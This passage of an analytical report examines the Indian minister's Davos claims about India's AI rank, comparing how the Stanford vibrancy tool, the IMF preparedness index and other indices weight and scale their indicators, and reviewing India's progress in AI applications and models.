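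Another problem is that an average lets a country make up for a weakness in one area with an equal strength in another. A country that scores 1 for infrastructure, 0 for skills and 0.5 for the rest gets the same total as one that scores 0.5 throughout. Yet the authors argue that infrastructure is of limited use without skilled workers. They considered a formula that would have limited such trade-offs, but objected that it could imply that strong innovation partly makes up for poor regulation. That objection applies more strongly to a simple average, which lets strong innovation make up for poor regulation completely.

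Outside critics have focused on what the index leaves out. Vota, who writes for people using technology in development work, argues that national scores hide gaps between cities and villages and between men and women, and that the index ignores whether AI systems work in local languages. Both points apply to India, where a national average covers more than a billion people and many languages. Vota also says the IMF index found that 48 per cent of countries scored zero on national AI policies, but the index has no such indicator. The figure matches one in Guite's presentation about a different index.

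Guite, an official of the Indian Economic Service, objected in November 2024 that the IMF's regulation dimension relies mainly on perceptions and ignores existing laws and rules. Guite's alternative scores countries on 40 criteria, including their AI laws, ethical guidelines and university programmes. India and China both got 16.5 points for national AI regulation, just behind the United States and Denmark, which got 18. India does much better when countries are scored on their written laws and policies, but Guite concedes that policy and practice may differ.

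## What does Stanford's ranking measure, and does it support the minister?

Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool ranked India third, as Vaishnaw told the panel. But it covers only 36 countries and compares the amount of AI activity in each, mostly by national totals. India scored 21.59, far behind China at 36.95 and the United States at 78.60. Vaishnaw also claimed that India ranked third in AI penetration, third in preparedness and second in talent. Only the talent claim matches a Stanford figure.

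### From 42 indicators to one score

The tool comes from the AI Index, a research project at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, define vibrancy as the level of AI activity, development and impact in a country. They wanted indicators that were specifically about AI, so they left out general ones such as the share of people who use the internet, which the IMF index includes. Their 2024 version had 42 indicators in eight groups, or "pillars":

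| Pillar | Share of the final score | Examples of indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 28.6% | Papers, citations, patents, notable models, GitHub projects |
| Economy | 22.9% | Private investment, newly funded companies, hiring, skills |
| Infrastructure | 17.1% | Supercomputers, semiconductor exports, internet speed |
| Policy and governance | 11.4% | A national AI strategy, AI laws, mentions of AI in parliament |
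| Responsible AI | 5.7% | Conference submissions on ethics and safety |
| Education | 5.7% | AI degree programmes taught in English |
| Public opinion | 5.7% | Number and tone of social media posts about AI |
| Diversity | 2.9% | Balance of women and men among people with AI skills |

The calculation starts with the same min-max normalisation as the IMF index, but the scale runs from 0 to 100. Each pillar score is then a weighted average of its indicators, and the final score is a weighted average of the pillars. If p is a country's score in a pillar and W is that pillar's weight, the formula is:

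vibrancy score = (W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + … + W₈p₈) / (W₁ + W₂ + … + W₈)

Four senior members of the AI Index team each gave every pillar and indicator a weight from 0 to 10, and the team used the median. They considered both how good the data were and how much each subject mattered. For example, they thought education was relatively important but gave it a weight of only 2 because the data favoured English-speaking countries. If a country had no figure for an indicator, the team used the median for all countries. India lacked figures for about six of the 42 indicators in 2023.

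Users can change the weights with sliders on the tool's website. Vanessa Parli, Stanford HAI's director of research, said in the institute's *Global AI Power Rankings* (2024) that the team added this feature because people have different ideas about what defines a country's standing in AI. India's rank depends on the weights chosen. In the 2024 release, India came third on the innovation sub-index, which covers research and infrastructure, while Luxembourg came third on the economic competitiveness sub-index.

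### India's marks for money and hiring

Two indicators from the economy pillar show how the arithmetic works for India. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), private investors put $4.09 billion into Indian AI companies in 2025, the sixth-largest total in the world. American companies received $285.88 billion. If the lowest country received almost nothing, India's mark for private investment is 4.09 / 285.88 × 100, or 1.43. India also had 108 newly funded AI companies, the fourth-largest number, against 1,953 in the United States. That gives it a mark of 5.53. The 2024 release gave investment a weight of 10 and new companies a weight of 9, so India's average for the two is:

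(10 × 1.43 + 9 × 5.53) / (10 + 9) = 3.4

The full pillar score extends this to seven more indicators.

America's total is so large that it pushes every other country's mark towards zero. The United Kingdom attracted $5.90 billion, almost 50% more than India, but its mark would be only 2.06. After weighting, the two countries' final scores would differ by about 0.02 points because of this measure. India's weakness in private investment therefore barely lowers its score relative to its closest rivals. Even China would get only 4.3, although the investment figures exclude Chinese government funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

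Hiring has a much larger effect. The AI Index records how fast AI hiring is growing relative to all hiring in a country, and India had the fastest growth in 2024. The fastest-growing country gets 100 for this indicator, which adds about 2.2 points to the final score under the 2024 weights, roughly 40 times what India would get for its private investment. The 2025 release has fewer indicators, so the exact numbers would differ, but any index built this way can give more points for fast growth from a small base than for a respectable share of a market that one country dominates.

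### A distant third

Vaishnaw was relying on the release of 24 November 2025, which Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025*. That release extended the data to 2024. AffairsCloud's *Stanford’s Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025*, a summary for exam candidates, explains that the team cut the number of indicators behind the ranking from 42 to 23 and merged education and diversity into a new talent pillar, which left seven pillars. Outlook Business was still describing the previous version. Stanford HAI's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, the introductory page on the institute's website, still gave the old numbers in June 2026.

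South Korea ranked fourth with 17.24, followed by the United Kingdom with 16.64 and Singapore with 16.43. Spain, the United Arab Emirates, Japan and Canada filled the rest of the top ten, with Canada tenth at 15.56. India was clearly third, more than four points ahead of South Korea, but its score was much closer to Canada's, six points below, than to second-placed China's, more than 15 points above.

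Fattorini and colleagues at Stanford had already described the ranking in tiers. In the results from 2017 to 2023, they saw the United States and China in a top tier, the United Kingdom and India in a "more stable middle tier", and countries such as France, Germany and Japan changing places below them. This is close to what Bremmer said on the panel, though he did not cite it. The tiers came from the 2024 release, and India has since overtaken the United Kingdom, but the gap between India and China in the newer scores gives little reason to move India up a tier.

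The ranking is still a considerable result for a country with India's income. An IANS report in Mathrubhumi (2025) noted that India was the only lower-middle-income country to rank so high. In research, Fattorini and colleagues put India first in citations of AI conference papers and third in AI journal articles for 2023. India was weaker in infrastructure, where the gap with the top two countries "remains stark", according to a commentary in The Sunday Guardian.

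### From seventh to third, or from fourth?

Indian newspapers reported that the country had risen from seventh place in 2023 to third in 2024, for example in Daily Excelsior's *India ranks 3rd in Stanford University Global AI Vibrancy tool*, a story from the news agency PTI. But a year earlier, Stanford had published a ranking for 2023 that put India fourth. Both 2023 rankings are genuine, and the later one uses the revised method.

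| Country | 2023, as published in 2024 | 2023, as revised in 2025 | 2024, as published in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 4th (25.54) | 7th | 3rd (21.59) |
| United Kingdom | 3rd (27.21) | 6th | 5th (16.64) |

The revision retroactively moved both countries down three places. India rose one place between the two headline rankings, but four places if its earlier rank is the revised one. Its headline score fell by almost four points, but this does not mean that AI activity in India shrank, because the two scores are based on different sets of indicators.

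The revised series better shows what changed between 2023 and 2024, because it doesn't compare an old method with a new one. India probably made a real gain. Less than one point separated fourth place from seventh in the 2024 results, so a small improvement could move a country up several places, but India finished well above that group. PTI credited research, the economy and talent, and noted that India had dropped five places on policy and governance.

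However, Fattorini and colleagues warned in 2024 that one year's unusually high or low figure could give a country a rank out of line with its history, and they planned to add three- or five-year averages. India's relative growth in AI hiring raises this concern, since it was 16.8 per cent in 2023 and about twice that in 2024.

Some accounts also get the years wrong. AI Spectrum India, for instance, wrote that India had climbed from seventh in 2024 to third in 2025. The data are for 2023 and 2024, so even the newer figures were more than a year old at the time of the Davos panel.

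India remains third in Stanford's latest ranking. Stanford HAI said in its 2026 AI Index report that it would update the tool by the end of the year, but in early December 2026 its website still listed the November 2025 release as the latest.

### What happens per person

The default ranking uses national totals for most of its indicators. The tool also offers a per-capita version.

For 2023 this version put Luxembourg first with 46.84, Singapore second with 43.72 and the United States third with 27.29. China, which ranks second by national totals, is not among the leaders. Fattorini and colleagues also name Finland, Ireland, Israel, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Sweden as countries that score especially well, but they do not name India.

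India would almost certainly fall in a per-capita ranking. Private AI investment in 2025 came to more than $800 per person in the United States and about $300 in Singapore, but less than $3 in India. Some indicators, such as internet speed and the growth of AI hiring, are already rates and would not change, which would limit India's fall.

Country totals are more useful for predicting where the next thousand AI start-ups will appear, because each start-up counts the same whatever the size of the country's population. Per-capita figures are better for judging how far AI has reached into ordinary life and work. Vaishnaw cited the totals while arguing that India's strength lay in spreading AI through its economy, but they are poor evidence for that claim.

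### Penetration

The tool has no figure for how widely people and companies use AI, which is what Vaishnaw may have meant by "penetration". Fattorini and colleagues considered including the percentage of businesses that use AI, but the available surveys covered too few countries.

The AI Index has published some survey data outside the tool, but they do not settle the matter. Its 2026 report cites a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 88 per cent of respondents in developing markets said their organisations used AI in at least one business function in 2025. That matched the worldwide figure, but the survey groups India with Latin America, the Middle East and North Africa. A high rank for vibrancy also does not imply a high rank for use, since the same report puts the United States only 24th in the world for adoption of generative AI, at 28.3 per cent of the population.

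He may instead have had in mind an indicator called relative AI skill penetration. It comes from the profiles on LinkedIn, the professional networking site, where members list their own skills. The calculation has several steps:

1. Count how often members in a country list each skill.
2. Reweight the counts with a method called TF-IDF, which gives less weight to skills that are common everywhere and more to those that are distinctive.
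3. Take the 50 most representative skills and calculate what share of them are AI skills.
4. Divide this share by a benchmark, such as the global average, comparing people in similar occupations.

For example, if 6 of the 50 skills most typical of an occupation in one country are AI skills, their share is 12 per cent. If the share for the same occupation worldwide is 8 per cent, the relative penetration is 1.5, meaning that AI skills are one and a half times as frequent in that country as in the benchmark.

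The AI Index report of 2025 ranked India second on this measure for 2015 to 2024, behind the United States. If Vaishnaw meant this figure, he placed India one rank too low. But the figure does not show what a listener would understand by "AI penetration". It compares people in the same occupation, so it shows that Indian engineers on LinkedIn list AI skills more often than engineers elsewhere. The result would be the same if India had half as many engineers. The measure also leaves out everyone who is not on LinkedIn, including most farmers, labourers and shopkeepers, and members may list skills they do not have.

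The indicator also has little influence on the overall ranking, because it makes up about 1.1 per cent of the final score under the 2024 weights. Two indicators that count social media discussion of AI, where India also ranked second in 2023, together make up about 3.5 per cent.

### Preparedness

Stanford's tool does not measure preparedness, so none of its rankings puts India third for it. In their comparison of AI indices, Fattorini and colleagues describe their own index, Stanford's, as a comparison of AI vibrancy, and the IMF's as covering readiness to adopt AI.

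Vaishnaw was most likely giving India's overall Stanford rank under another name. C4S Courses, an Indian exam-preparation site, also described the ranking as a measure of national "artificial intelligence preparedness". In June 2026, *India Top AI-Ready Nation, Least Concentrated Equity Market* (2026), a story from the news agency ANI, reported that the bank J.P. Morgan had placed India third in AI readiness, behind the United States and China. The bank's report called the United States the most "vibrant and prepared" country, which suggests that its source was also Stanford's tool. If so, the story repeats the Stanford ranking and adds no second opinion in India's favour.

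The mix-up mattered more at Davos than it would have in a newspaper, because Vaishnaw was answering what he took to be an IMF judgement about preparedness. He cited Stanford's rank in reply, so the audience could easily have concluded that Stanford and the IMF had measured the same thing and disagreed.

### Talent

The claim to second place in talent has the best support. It fits India's rank for relative AI skill penetration and may also refer to the talent pillar in the 2025 release. *India Soars to No. 3 in Global AI Race*, another news report on the release, links a second place worldwide to the scale and depth of India's AI workforce and education. Mathrubhumi, less exactly, puts India among the top three in talent.

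AffairsCloud contradicts this by placing China second in every pillar, which would leave India no higher than third in talent. It seems unlikely that China came second in all seven. In the 2024 release, the United Kingdom came second on the sub-index for policy and public engagement. If AffairsCloud is wrong, it probably assumed that the country in second place overall was also second in every pillar.

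Vaishnaw therefore had grounds for saying "second", but "talent" can mean several things, including the number of people with AI skills and the share of the workforce that has them. A country might also have many competent AI engineers but few researchers who can design a frontier model. The skill penetration figure shows how common AI skills are within occupations, which is not enough to distinguish these cases.

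Another popular statistic measures growth in AI talent concentration, the share of a country's LinkedIn members who list AI skills or work in AI jobs. India's share rose by 252 per cent between 2016 and 2024, to about three and a half times its earlier level. This was the largest increase of any country in the comparison, ahead of Costa Rica (240 per cent) and Portugal (237 per cent). A high growth rate does not show that a country, whether India or Costa Rica, is a leading AI power, since a small share can multiply quickly. Fattorini and colleagues advise caution with these figures because LinkedIn's coverage varies between countries.

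### Hiring at home, leaving for abroad

A Press Information Bureau document of February 2026 states that India "leads global AI talent acquisition" with annual hiring growth of about 33 per cent, and cites Stanford's AI Index report of 2025. In that report, India ranks first for 2024 with 33.4 per cent, followed by Brazil with 30.8 per cent and Saudi Arabia with 28.7 per cent.

LinkedIn calculates the 33.4 per cent figure by dividing the hiring rate for AI workers by the hiring rate for all workers, measuring how much that ratio has changed over a year, and averaging the result over 12 months. The ratio can rise because AI hiring grows or because other hiring falls, so the figure does not mean that Indian companies hired 33.4 per cent more AI workers than the year before. If the hiring rate for AI workers stayed the same but the overall rate fell by 10 per cent, the ratio would rise by about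 11 per cent. India's large increase does show that employers there were shifting towards AI skills faster than employers elsewhere.

"Talent acquisition" is a misleading name for it, because more AI workers were leaving India than moving there. The AI Index also tracks net migration, the number of AI workers who move into a country minus the number who move out, per 10,000 LinkedIn members. India's figure for 2024 was −1.55. In a country with 100 million members, that would be a net loss of 15,500 people in a year. The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Luxembourg were among the countries with net gains.

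Fast hiring and emigration can happen together. India trains large numbers of engineers, so its companies can hire more AI workers every year even though some of the best-paid jobs are in California or Dubai. Not every departure is a permanent loss, since some emigrants send money home, return with experience or start companies that hire in India. But LinkedIn's figures cannot show who leaves, and losing a few hundred experienced researchers would hurt a country trying to build its own models far more than losing as many new graduates.

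## Why is India third on one index and 72nd on another?

India ranks third on Stanford's index and 72nd on the IMF's mainly because the two measure different things. Stanford mostly adds up the AI activity in a country. The IMF measures general conditions such as internet access and schooling, nearly always relative to the country's size. A country with a huge population, many programmers and a low average income does well on the first and poorly on the second. The IMF also ranks many more countries, which explains about half of the 69-place gap, while the age of the data explains very little.

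### A smaller field of countries

Stanford ranks only 36 countries, most of them rich, so India could not have come 72nd there. Fattorini and colleagues included countries for which they had, on average over three years, at least 70 per cent of the data. They added six that fell short of that threshold but seemed strategically important, such as Russia and Saudi Arabia.

Ranking only Stanford's countries by their IMF scores removes this difference. India scores 0.49. A chart from the BIS, a Swiss-based bank that serves central banks, ranks 29 economies by IMF score, and all 19 of the other Stanford countries on it are above India. Denmark, the Netherlands, Finland and Estonia score at least 0.76, and Mandon puts New Zealand and Norway above 0.7. That makes 25 countries ahead of India. The remaining ten are Russia and nine members of the euro area, including Germany, France and Portugal. The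 nine almost certainly score higher than India too, since the average for advanced economies is 0.68, and Russia probably does as well.

Among the 36 countries that Stanford covers, India ranks third on Stanford's index and probably last on the IMF's. Removing the countries that Stanford doesn't cover improves India's IMF rank from 72nd to 36th, because 36 of them, including Chile, Thailand and Indonesia, scored higher than India. But its relative position gets worse, because all the countries that scored lower than India are removed too.

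Adding the missing countries to Stanford's index would probably make little difference to India's rank, because few of them do much AI work. Taiwan, with its chip industry, is the main exception.

### Totals and rates

Under Stanford's 2024 weights, national totals such as papers, supercomputers and dollars invested make up about 76 per cent of the final score. The rest comes mostly from rates, such as internet speed and the growth of AI hiring. The IMF's index uses mostly rates, such as secure servers per million people and research spending per unit of GDP. Only one of its 29 indicators, frontier technology readiness, uses numbers of papers and patents.

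In an invented example, country A has 1.4 billion people and country B has 6 million. A third country has no AI workers and sets the bottom of the scale.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| AI workers | 420,000 | 12,000 |
| Score by total (0 to 100) | 100 | 2.9 |
| AI workers per 100,000 people | 30 | 200 |
| Score per head (0 to 100) | 15 | 100 |

The same worker counts put A first in total and B first per head. To match B per head, A would need 2.8 million AI workers, almost seven times as many as it has. To match A's total, B would need 7 per cent of its whole population to be AI workers. Neither is likely to happen soon, so the choice of measure practically decides which country ranks higher.

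A country can also have a strong local industry despite a low national rate. If 300,000 of A's AI workers live around one city of 15 million people, that city has ten times as many AI workers per head as country B.

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission, advises scaling data by size when comparing small and large countries. It mentions population, income and trade as possible measures of size, and the choice can matter a great deal for India. Per head of population, British AI companies received about 30 times as much private investment as Indian ones in 2025. But relative to GDP, which is roughly $4 trillion in each country, Indian companies received about two-thirds as much as British ones.

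### Is China too big to rank high?

A country's size has little effect on its score in the IMF index, although Georgieva told the panel that size kept China from the top. If China merged with an exact copy of itself, its population would double, but its tariffs, average years of schooling and internet users per 100 people would stay the same. Its score might rise slightly because it would have more papers and patents.

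She may have meant that it is harder for a large country to bring every region up to Denmark's level. This is reasonable, and Mandon argues something similar about the United States. But if size explained China's rank, China should do especially badly in digital infrastructure, because it has so many people to connect over such a large area.

Infrastructure is China's best dimension. Deccan Chronicle and *AI Preparedness Index* (2024), a summary from the Indian coaching company Khan Global Studies, both put China slightly ahead of the United States in infrastructure. China trails by 0.03 each in human capital and innovation, and by 0.07 in regulation and ethics. Regulation accounts for more than half of the overall gap of 0.13, and its indicators concern the quality of laws and government, which do not depend directly on population. Mandon adds that China's trade barriers and its restrictions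 on the movement of capital and people may lower its innovation score.

The United States has the third-largest population in the world and was among Georgieva's top three. India has about as many people as China but ranks 41 places lower on the IMF index, so size cannot explain the difference. More accurately, China's size adds little to its score on the IMF index but a great deal to its score on Stanford's.

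### AI work and general conditions

The indexes also differ in what they measure, since the IMF scores how well prepared a country is for AI and Stanford scores how much AI work it does. A country can be very well prepared without doing an unusual amount of AI work, even for its size. Denmark, for example, has the second-highest IMF score, but Fattorini and colleagues do not name it among the countries that do especially well on Stanford's per-capita ranking.

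The two indices have little data in common. If a laboratory in Bengaluru publishes a hundred AI papers, India's Stanford score rises a little and its IMF score hardly changes. If a million villagers in Bihar get their first internet connection, India's IMF score rises, but its Stanford score might not, because the only internet measure in the Stanford index is connection speed. India does a great deal of AI work, but its general economic conditions are close to the emerging-market average. The two ranks are compatible, so Vaishnaw could not disprove one by citing the other.

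### One year's difference

Stanford's latest ranking uses data for 2024, while the IMF's uses data from 2023 or earlier. Stanford originally ranked India fourth for 2023, then revised that to seventh. Using Stanford's 2023 ranking would therefore narrow the gap by one place or four, depending on whether the original or revised figure is used.

A new edition of the IMF index could shift India's rank a little, but a large jump is unlikely. Mandon tested 67 historical, political and economic variables to find the best predictors of a country's IMF score. Life expectancy, higher education and the size of the economy in 1960 were among the strongest. Readiness seems to depend on conditions that take decades to build.

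### What an average can hide

The OECD handbook describes weights, including equal ones, as "essentially value judgements". In a weighted average, the weights also determine how much of a gain in one score makes up for a loss in another. The 2024 version of Stanford's index gave research a weight of 10 and public opinion a weight of 2, so one extra point for research made up for losing five points for public opinion.

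This can help an uneven country a lot. India's marks for private investment and newly funded companies averaged only 3.4 out of 100. Adding its 100 for growth in AI hiring, which has a weight of 6, changes the average to:

(10 × 1.43 + 9 × 5.53 + 6 × 100) / 25 = 26.6

One first place has made up for two very low marks.

The handbook suggests a geometric mean for people who want to limit such trade-offs. It multiplies the marks instead of adding them, so a low mark pulls the result down much further. With the same weights:

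(1.43¹⁰ × 5.53⁹ × 100⁶)^(1/25) = 6.4

Nearly every other country would lose points too. The geometric mean also has a serious drawback here, because min-max normalisation gives the lowest country a 0, and a single 0 makes its overall score 0, however high its other marks are.

The same test makes almost no difference to India's IMF score, because its scores in the four dimensions are fairly even. The ordinary average and the geometric mean both come to 0.49. India's low IMF rank therefore reflects middling scores in almost every dimension rather than one very low score.

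An index can also count the same strength twice. Stanford's 2024 version included both the number of supercomputers in a country and their combined computing power. Together they made up 8.8 per cent of the score, more than public opinion and diversity combined. This double counting probably lowered India's score, because infrastructure is one of its weaknesses. The IMF counts internet users, mobile subscriptions and two kinds of broadband subscription separately, though countries with many of one tend to have many of the others.

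But closely related indicators may still measure different things. The handbook gives the example of two figures from 2003, the share of firms that used the internet and the share that had a website. Their correlation was 0.88, where 1 is the maximum, but a firm can use the internet without having a website.

### India against economies like its own

Mandon tried to separate how ready a country is for AI from how advanced its economy is. The measure of the latter is economic complexity, which is high when a country exports and researches many sophisticated things. Mandon fitted a line through the results for 125 countries:

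expected IMF score = a + b × economic complexity

Here a and b are the line's parameters. Complexity alone accounted for 79 per cent of the variation between countries, or 70 per cent when Mandon weighted them by population. Mandon then repeated the analysis within income groups. A country counted as an "overperformer" if it scored above the line and above the typical score for its group.

India passed both tests among 43 low-income and lower-middle-income countries, as did Ghana, Morocco, Rwanda, Sri Lanka, Tunisia and Vietnam. China passed in a higher income group. The United States did not pass, because its score was about what would be expected for an economy that complex. Mandon got the same list of overperformers without weighting countries by population, so India's place on it does not depend on its large population.

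India's standing depends on the comparison group. The threshold for the 43 poorer countries was 0.4, which India easily exceeded. Mandon also compared 69 lower- and upper-middle-income countries, with a threshold of 0.5, which India narrowly missed with 0.49. India is ahead of most countries at its income level but roughly average among middle-income countries as a whole.

In the World Bank's *AI readiness is a policy choice*, a summary of the study, Mandon calls higher-than-expected scores "the fingerprints of deliberate policy choices". That goes too far, because the gap between a country's actual and predicted scores contains everything that economic complexity misses, including data errors. For India, Mandon points to training programmes and ethical principles in government strategy papers from 2018 and 2023. But the IMF does not score AI strategies, and a plan published in 2023 can hardly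 have affected survey answers from several years earlier.

The summary is more convincing when it suggests that governments compare themselves with countries in similar circumstances instead of with Singapore. By that standard India does well, since it scores higher than Sri Lanka and Bangladesh.

### Three other indices

Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) put India 27th in the 2025 Government AI Readiness Index, which the British consultancy Oxford Insights publishes. UNCTAD (2025), the United Nations trade and development body, ranked it 36th in readiness for frontier technologies, which include AI. India's place varies enormously between indices, but all four put it behind China:

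| Index | What it measures | India | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | The amount of AI activity in a country | 3rd of 36 | 2nd |
| Oxford Insights | How far a government can use AI to benefit the public | 27th of 195 | 8th |
| UNCTAD | Readiness for new technologies | 36th | 21st |
| IMF | Readiness to adopt AI | 72nd of 174 | 31st |

The Oxford Insights result is from the corrected edition of January 2026, which replaced a December edition with wrong scores. India got 96 out of 100 for policy capacity, which covers a government's plans and its commitment to them. Only Australia, Egypt, Serbia and the United Kingdom scored higher, and the United States got 92.5. India scored 54.85 and came 25th for the development and diffusion of AI, which covers the maturity of the industry and the supply of skilled people. Iida and colleagues think China's true position is probably higher than eighth,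 because outsiders cannot see much of its government's work.

UNCTAD's result is not entirely independent of the IMF's, since the IMF takes its frontier technology indicator from UNCTAD.

A third index is closer to the argument at Davos because it has official tiers. *AIIPI 2026* (Taieb, Zanuso and colleagues, 2026), a paper from France's development agency, scores 193 countries on their potential to attract AI investment, with weights based on a statistical analysis of actual AI investment. The number of research articles a country produces makes up about 31 per cent of its score and its population another 6 per cent, and both favour India.

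Countries that score 76 or more are "global leaders". The lower tiers are advanced potential (51 to 75), consolidating potential (26 to 50) and emerging potential (under 26). Taieb and colleagues name India as the leader of South Asia, where the average score is 49, but they find global leaders only in North America and parts of Europe and East Asia. India is therefore outside their top tier and probably in the second.

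### Where could a line be drawn?

Stanford's index has no official tiers, but its scores show where the largest gaps are:

| Country | Score for 2024 | Lead over the next country |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 78.60 | 41.65 |
| China | 36.95 | 15.36 |
| India | 21.59 | 4.35 |
| South Korea | 17.24 | 0.60 |
| United Kingdom | 16.64 | 0.21 |

With a cut-off of 50, the first group is the United States alone. Lowering it to 30 adds China, to 20 adds India, and to 17 adds South Korea. Any cut-off above 17.24 and no higher than 21.59 gives a first group of three countries, with India third. Vaishnaw's claim is therefore possible on these numbers, but he would have to draw the line at the third-largest gap and justify ignoring the two larger ones.

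That first group would also be strange, since the American score is 3.6 times India's. The OECD handbook notes the common objection that such thresholds are arbitrary and treat a country barely above the line the same as one far above it.

Another approach is cluster analysis, which groups similar countries. In one version, the groups are those that keep scores as close as possible to their group's average. If the five countries above are split into two groups, the United States is alone and the other four are together. If they are split into three, the United States and China are each alone, and India is with South Korea and the United Kingdom.

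India's case is still stronger than it was a year earlier. In Stanford's original results for 2023, India ranked behind the United Kingdom, so any cut-off that put India in the first group would also have put the United Kingdom there.

On the other indices, the first group would have to be much larger to include India. It would contain at least 27 countries on the Oxford Insights index and 36 on UNCTAD's. On the IMF's, it would contain about 72, including Chile, Thailand and Indonesia.

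## How far has India got in each of the five layers?

India is working on all five layers of AI, as Vaishnaw told the panel, but it does not clearly lead in any. It is strongest in applications, because its software industry already sells services around the world. In independent tests in April 2026, its best model scored below American, Chinese and French models of similar size. India has no factory that can make advanced AI chips, and it has not yet built most of the data-centre capacity it expects by 2030.

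### A missing premise

In the Digital Watch transcript, Vaishnaw divided AI into applications, models, chips, infrastructure and energy. He said India was "making very good progress in all the five layers", and gave this as his reason for putting it in the first group. The argument works only if a country that makes good progress in every layer must be one of the leaders, which he did not say and which would be hard to defend.

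Saudi Arabia passes the same test. Al-Falih told the panel that his country was investing "across the technology stack", and cited data centres, servers, applications, an Arabic language model and an advantage in energy. Many other countries have a few AI start-ups, some data centres and plans for a chip plant. But a country can matter a great deal because of a single layer, as the Netherlands does through ASML.

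Fast progress also doesn't mean a country ranks high. If one country goes from 1,000 GPUs to 10,000 while another goes from 1 million to 2 million, the first has grown much faster but is further behind in the number of GPUs. Even Vaishnaw's strongest claim, about applications, was a prediction that India "will probably be the biggest supplier of services to the world".

### Applications: how many people use AI?

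Smith's figures of 25 per cent for the global north and 14 per cent for the global south came from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026). India's rate for the same half-year was 15.7 per cent, a little above the average for the south but below the world average. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) gives these shares of people aged 15 to 64 who had used generative AI:

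| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 25.9% | 30.7% | 37.1% |
| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% |
| Global north | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% |
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% |
| India | 14.2% | 15.7% | 17.6% |
| China | 15.4% | 16.3% | 16.4% |
| Global south | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% |

India ranked 64th of 147 economies in the second half of 2025 and 63rd in the first quarter of 2026. If Vaishnaw meant these rates when he claimed third place for "AI penetration", he overstated India's rank by about 60 places.

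India's rate grew by 24 per cent over the three periods, against 19 per cent for the United States and 20 per cent for the north as a whole. But India started from a lower rate, so its gap with the north widened from 8.7 percentage points to 9.9. In the second quarter of 2026 the averages rose again, to 28.8 per cent in the north and 16.2 per cent in the south, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). South Korea reached 40.6 per cent.

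India does much better on totals than on per-person measures, as it does on Stanford's index. It has nearly a billion people of working age, so 17.6 per cent is about 170 million users, more than twice as many as in the United States.

India overtook China in these figures in early 2026, but the comparison is shaky. Microsoft starts with anonymised data on the use of its own products, then adjusts for internet access, population and the market shares of devices and operating systems. Coverage is limited in parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). India's figure probably depends heavily on the adjustments too, because most Indians go online with phones that do not run Microsoft's operating system.

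Microsoft attributes the gap in AI use between north and south to electricity, internet access and digital skills. About 66 per cent of people in the south use the internet, against 90 per cent in the north. If the south matched the north's rate, and the same share of its internet users used AI as now, about 21 per cent of its people would use AI instead of 15.4 per cent, closing just under half of the gap. Skills, languages, incomes and kinds of work would have to account for the rest.

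Language may matter a good deal in India, whose constitution lists 22 languages besides English. South Korea's rate rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025, after OpenAI released a model that was much better at Korean. That is encouraging for India, but it also shows that AI can spread quickly through a country that uses an American model.

### Applications: services at home and abroad

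Indians who use AI at work seem to use it in advanced ways. Rediff's *India's AI Professionals Redefine Workflows, Outpacing Global Peers* (2026) reported on a Microsoft survey in which 32 per cent of India's AI users ran AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, for multi-step work. This was the highest share of any country and double the world average. But the figure covers only people who already use AI, so a country could score well with a few very skilled users. Microsoft also sells such tools, and Rediff's examples of Indian companies, Infosys, TCS and Wipro, use its Copilot assistant.

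Vaishnaw's prediction rests on the industry those companies belong to. Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) puts the revenue of India's "AI-powered technology sector" at around $280 billion in 2025. That is roughly the revenue of the country's entire technology industry, most of it from exports. It includes call centres, software maintenance and outsourced programming that may involve no AI. The figure therefore gives an idea of how many customers India could sell AI services to, but doesn't measure how many are buying them.

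It is unclear whether AI will help this industry. Much of it charges clients for engineers' time, so an AI tool that halves the hours a job takes could halve the bill. Vaishnaw told the panel that the industry had to pivot towards AI services for Indian and foreign companies. Microsoft suggests that cheaper software may lead companies to order more of it. The number of software developers employed in the United States rose by 8.5 per cent in 2025, to about 2.2 million, even as AI tools wrote more code. But these are American jobs, and clients could still cut the routine work they send abroad.

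At home, the government already runs some services. Kisan e-Mitra, a chatbot for farmers who receive a state income payment, works in 11 regional languages and had answered more than 9.5 million queries by February 2026, according to the Press Information Bureau. More than 90 million farmers receive the payment, so the chatbot had answered about one query for every ten of them. Bhashini, a government language platform, handles 36 languages in text and 22 in speech. A larger farm advice service, Bharat-VISTAAR, was still a proposal in that year's budget.

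Vaishnaw spoke of teaching AI skills to 10 million people, around 1 per cent of Indians of working age. A separate scheme for AI research and training supports 500 doctoral students, 5,000 postgraduates and 8,000 undergraduates. The larger programme could help spread AI through offices and shops, but the smaller one is more likely to produce people who can build models.

By November 2026, Vaishnaw was emphasizing this first layer most. Rediff's *Union Minister Vaishnaw* (2026) reported that he wanted India to become "the application capital of the world" for AI and saw good progress in models for farming, health care and education. This is more modest than his position in Davos, because it describes leadership in one layer as a goal.

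### Models: what India released in 2026

Vaishnaw told the panel that India already had a "bouquet" of models in use, and that models of 20 to 50 billion parameters could do most work. At the time, India's best-known developer, the Bengaluru start-up Sarvam AI, had a model in that range, the 23.6-billion-parameter Sarvam M, which it had adapted from the French model Mistral Small. The models that Indian developers had trained from scratch were smaller. Sarvam-1 had about 2 billion parameters, and PARAM-1, from the government-backed research consortium BharatGen, had 2.9 billion.

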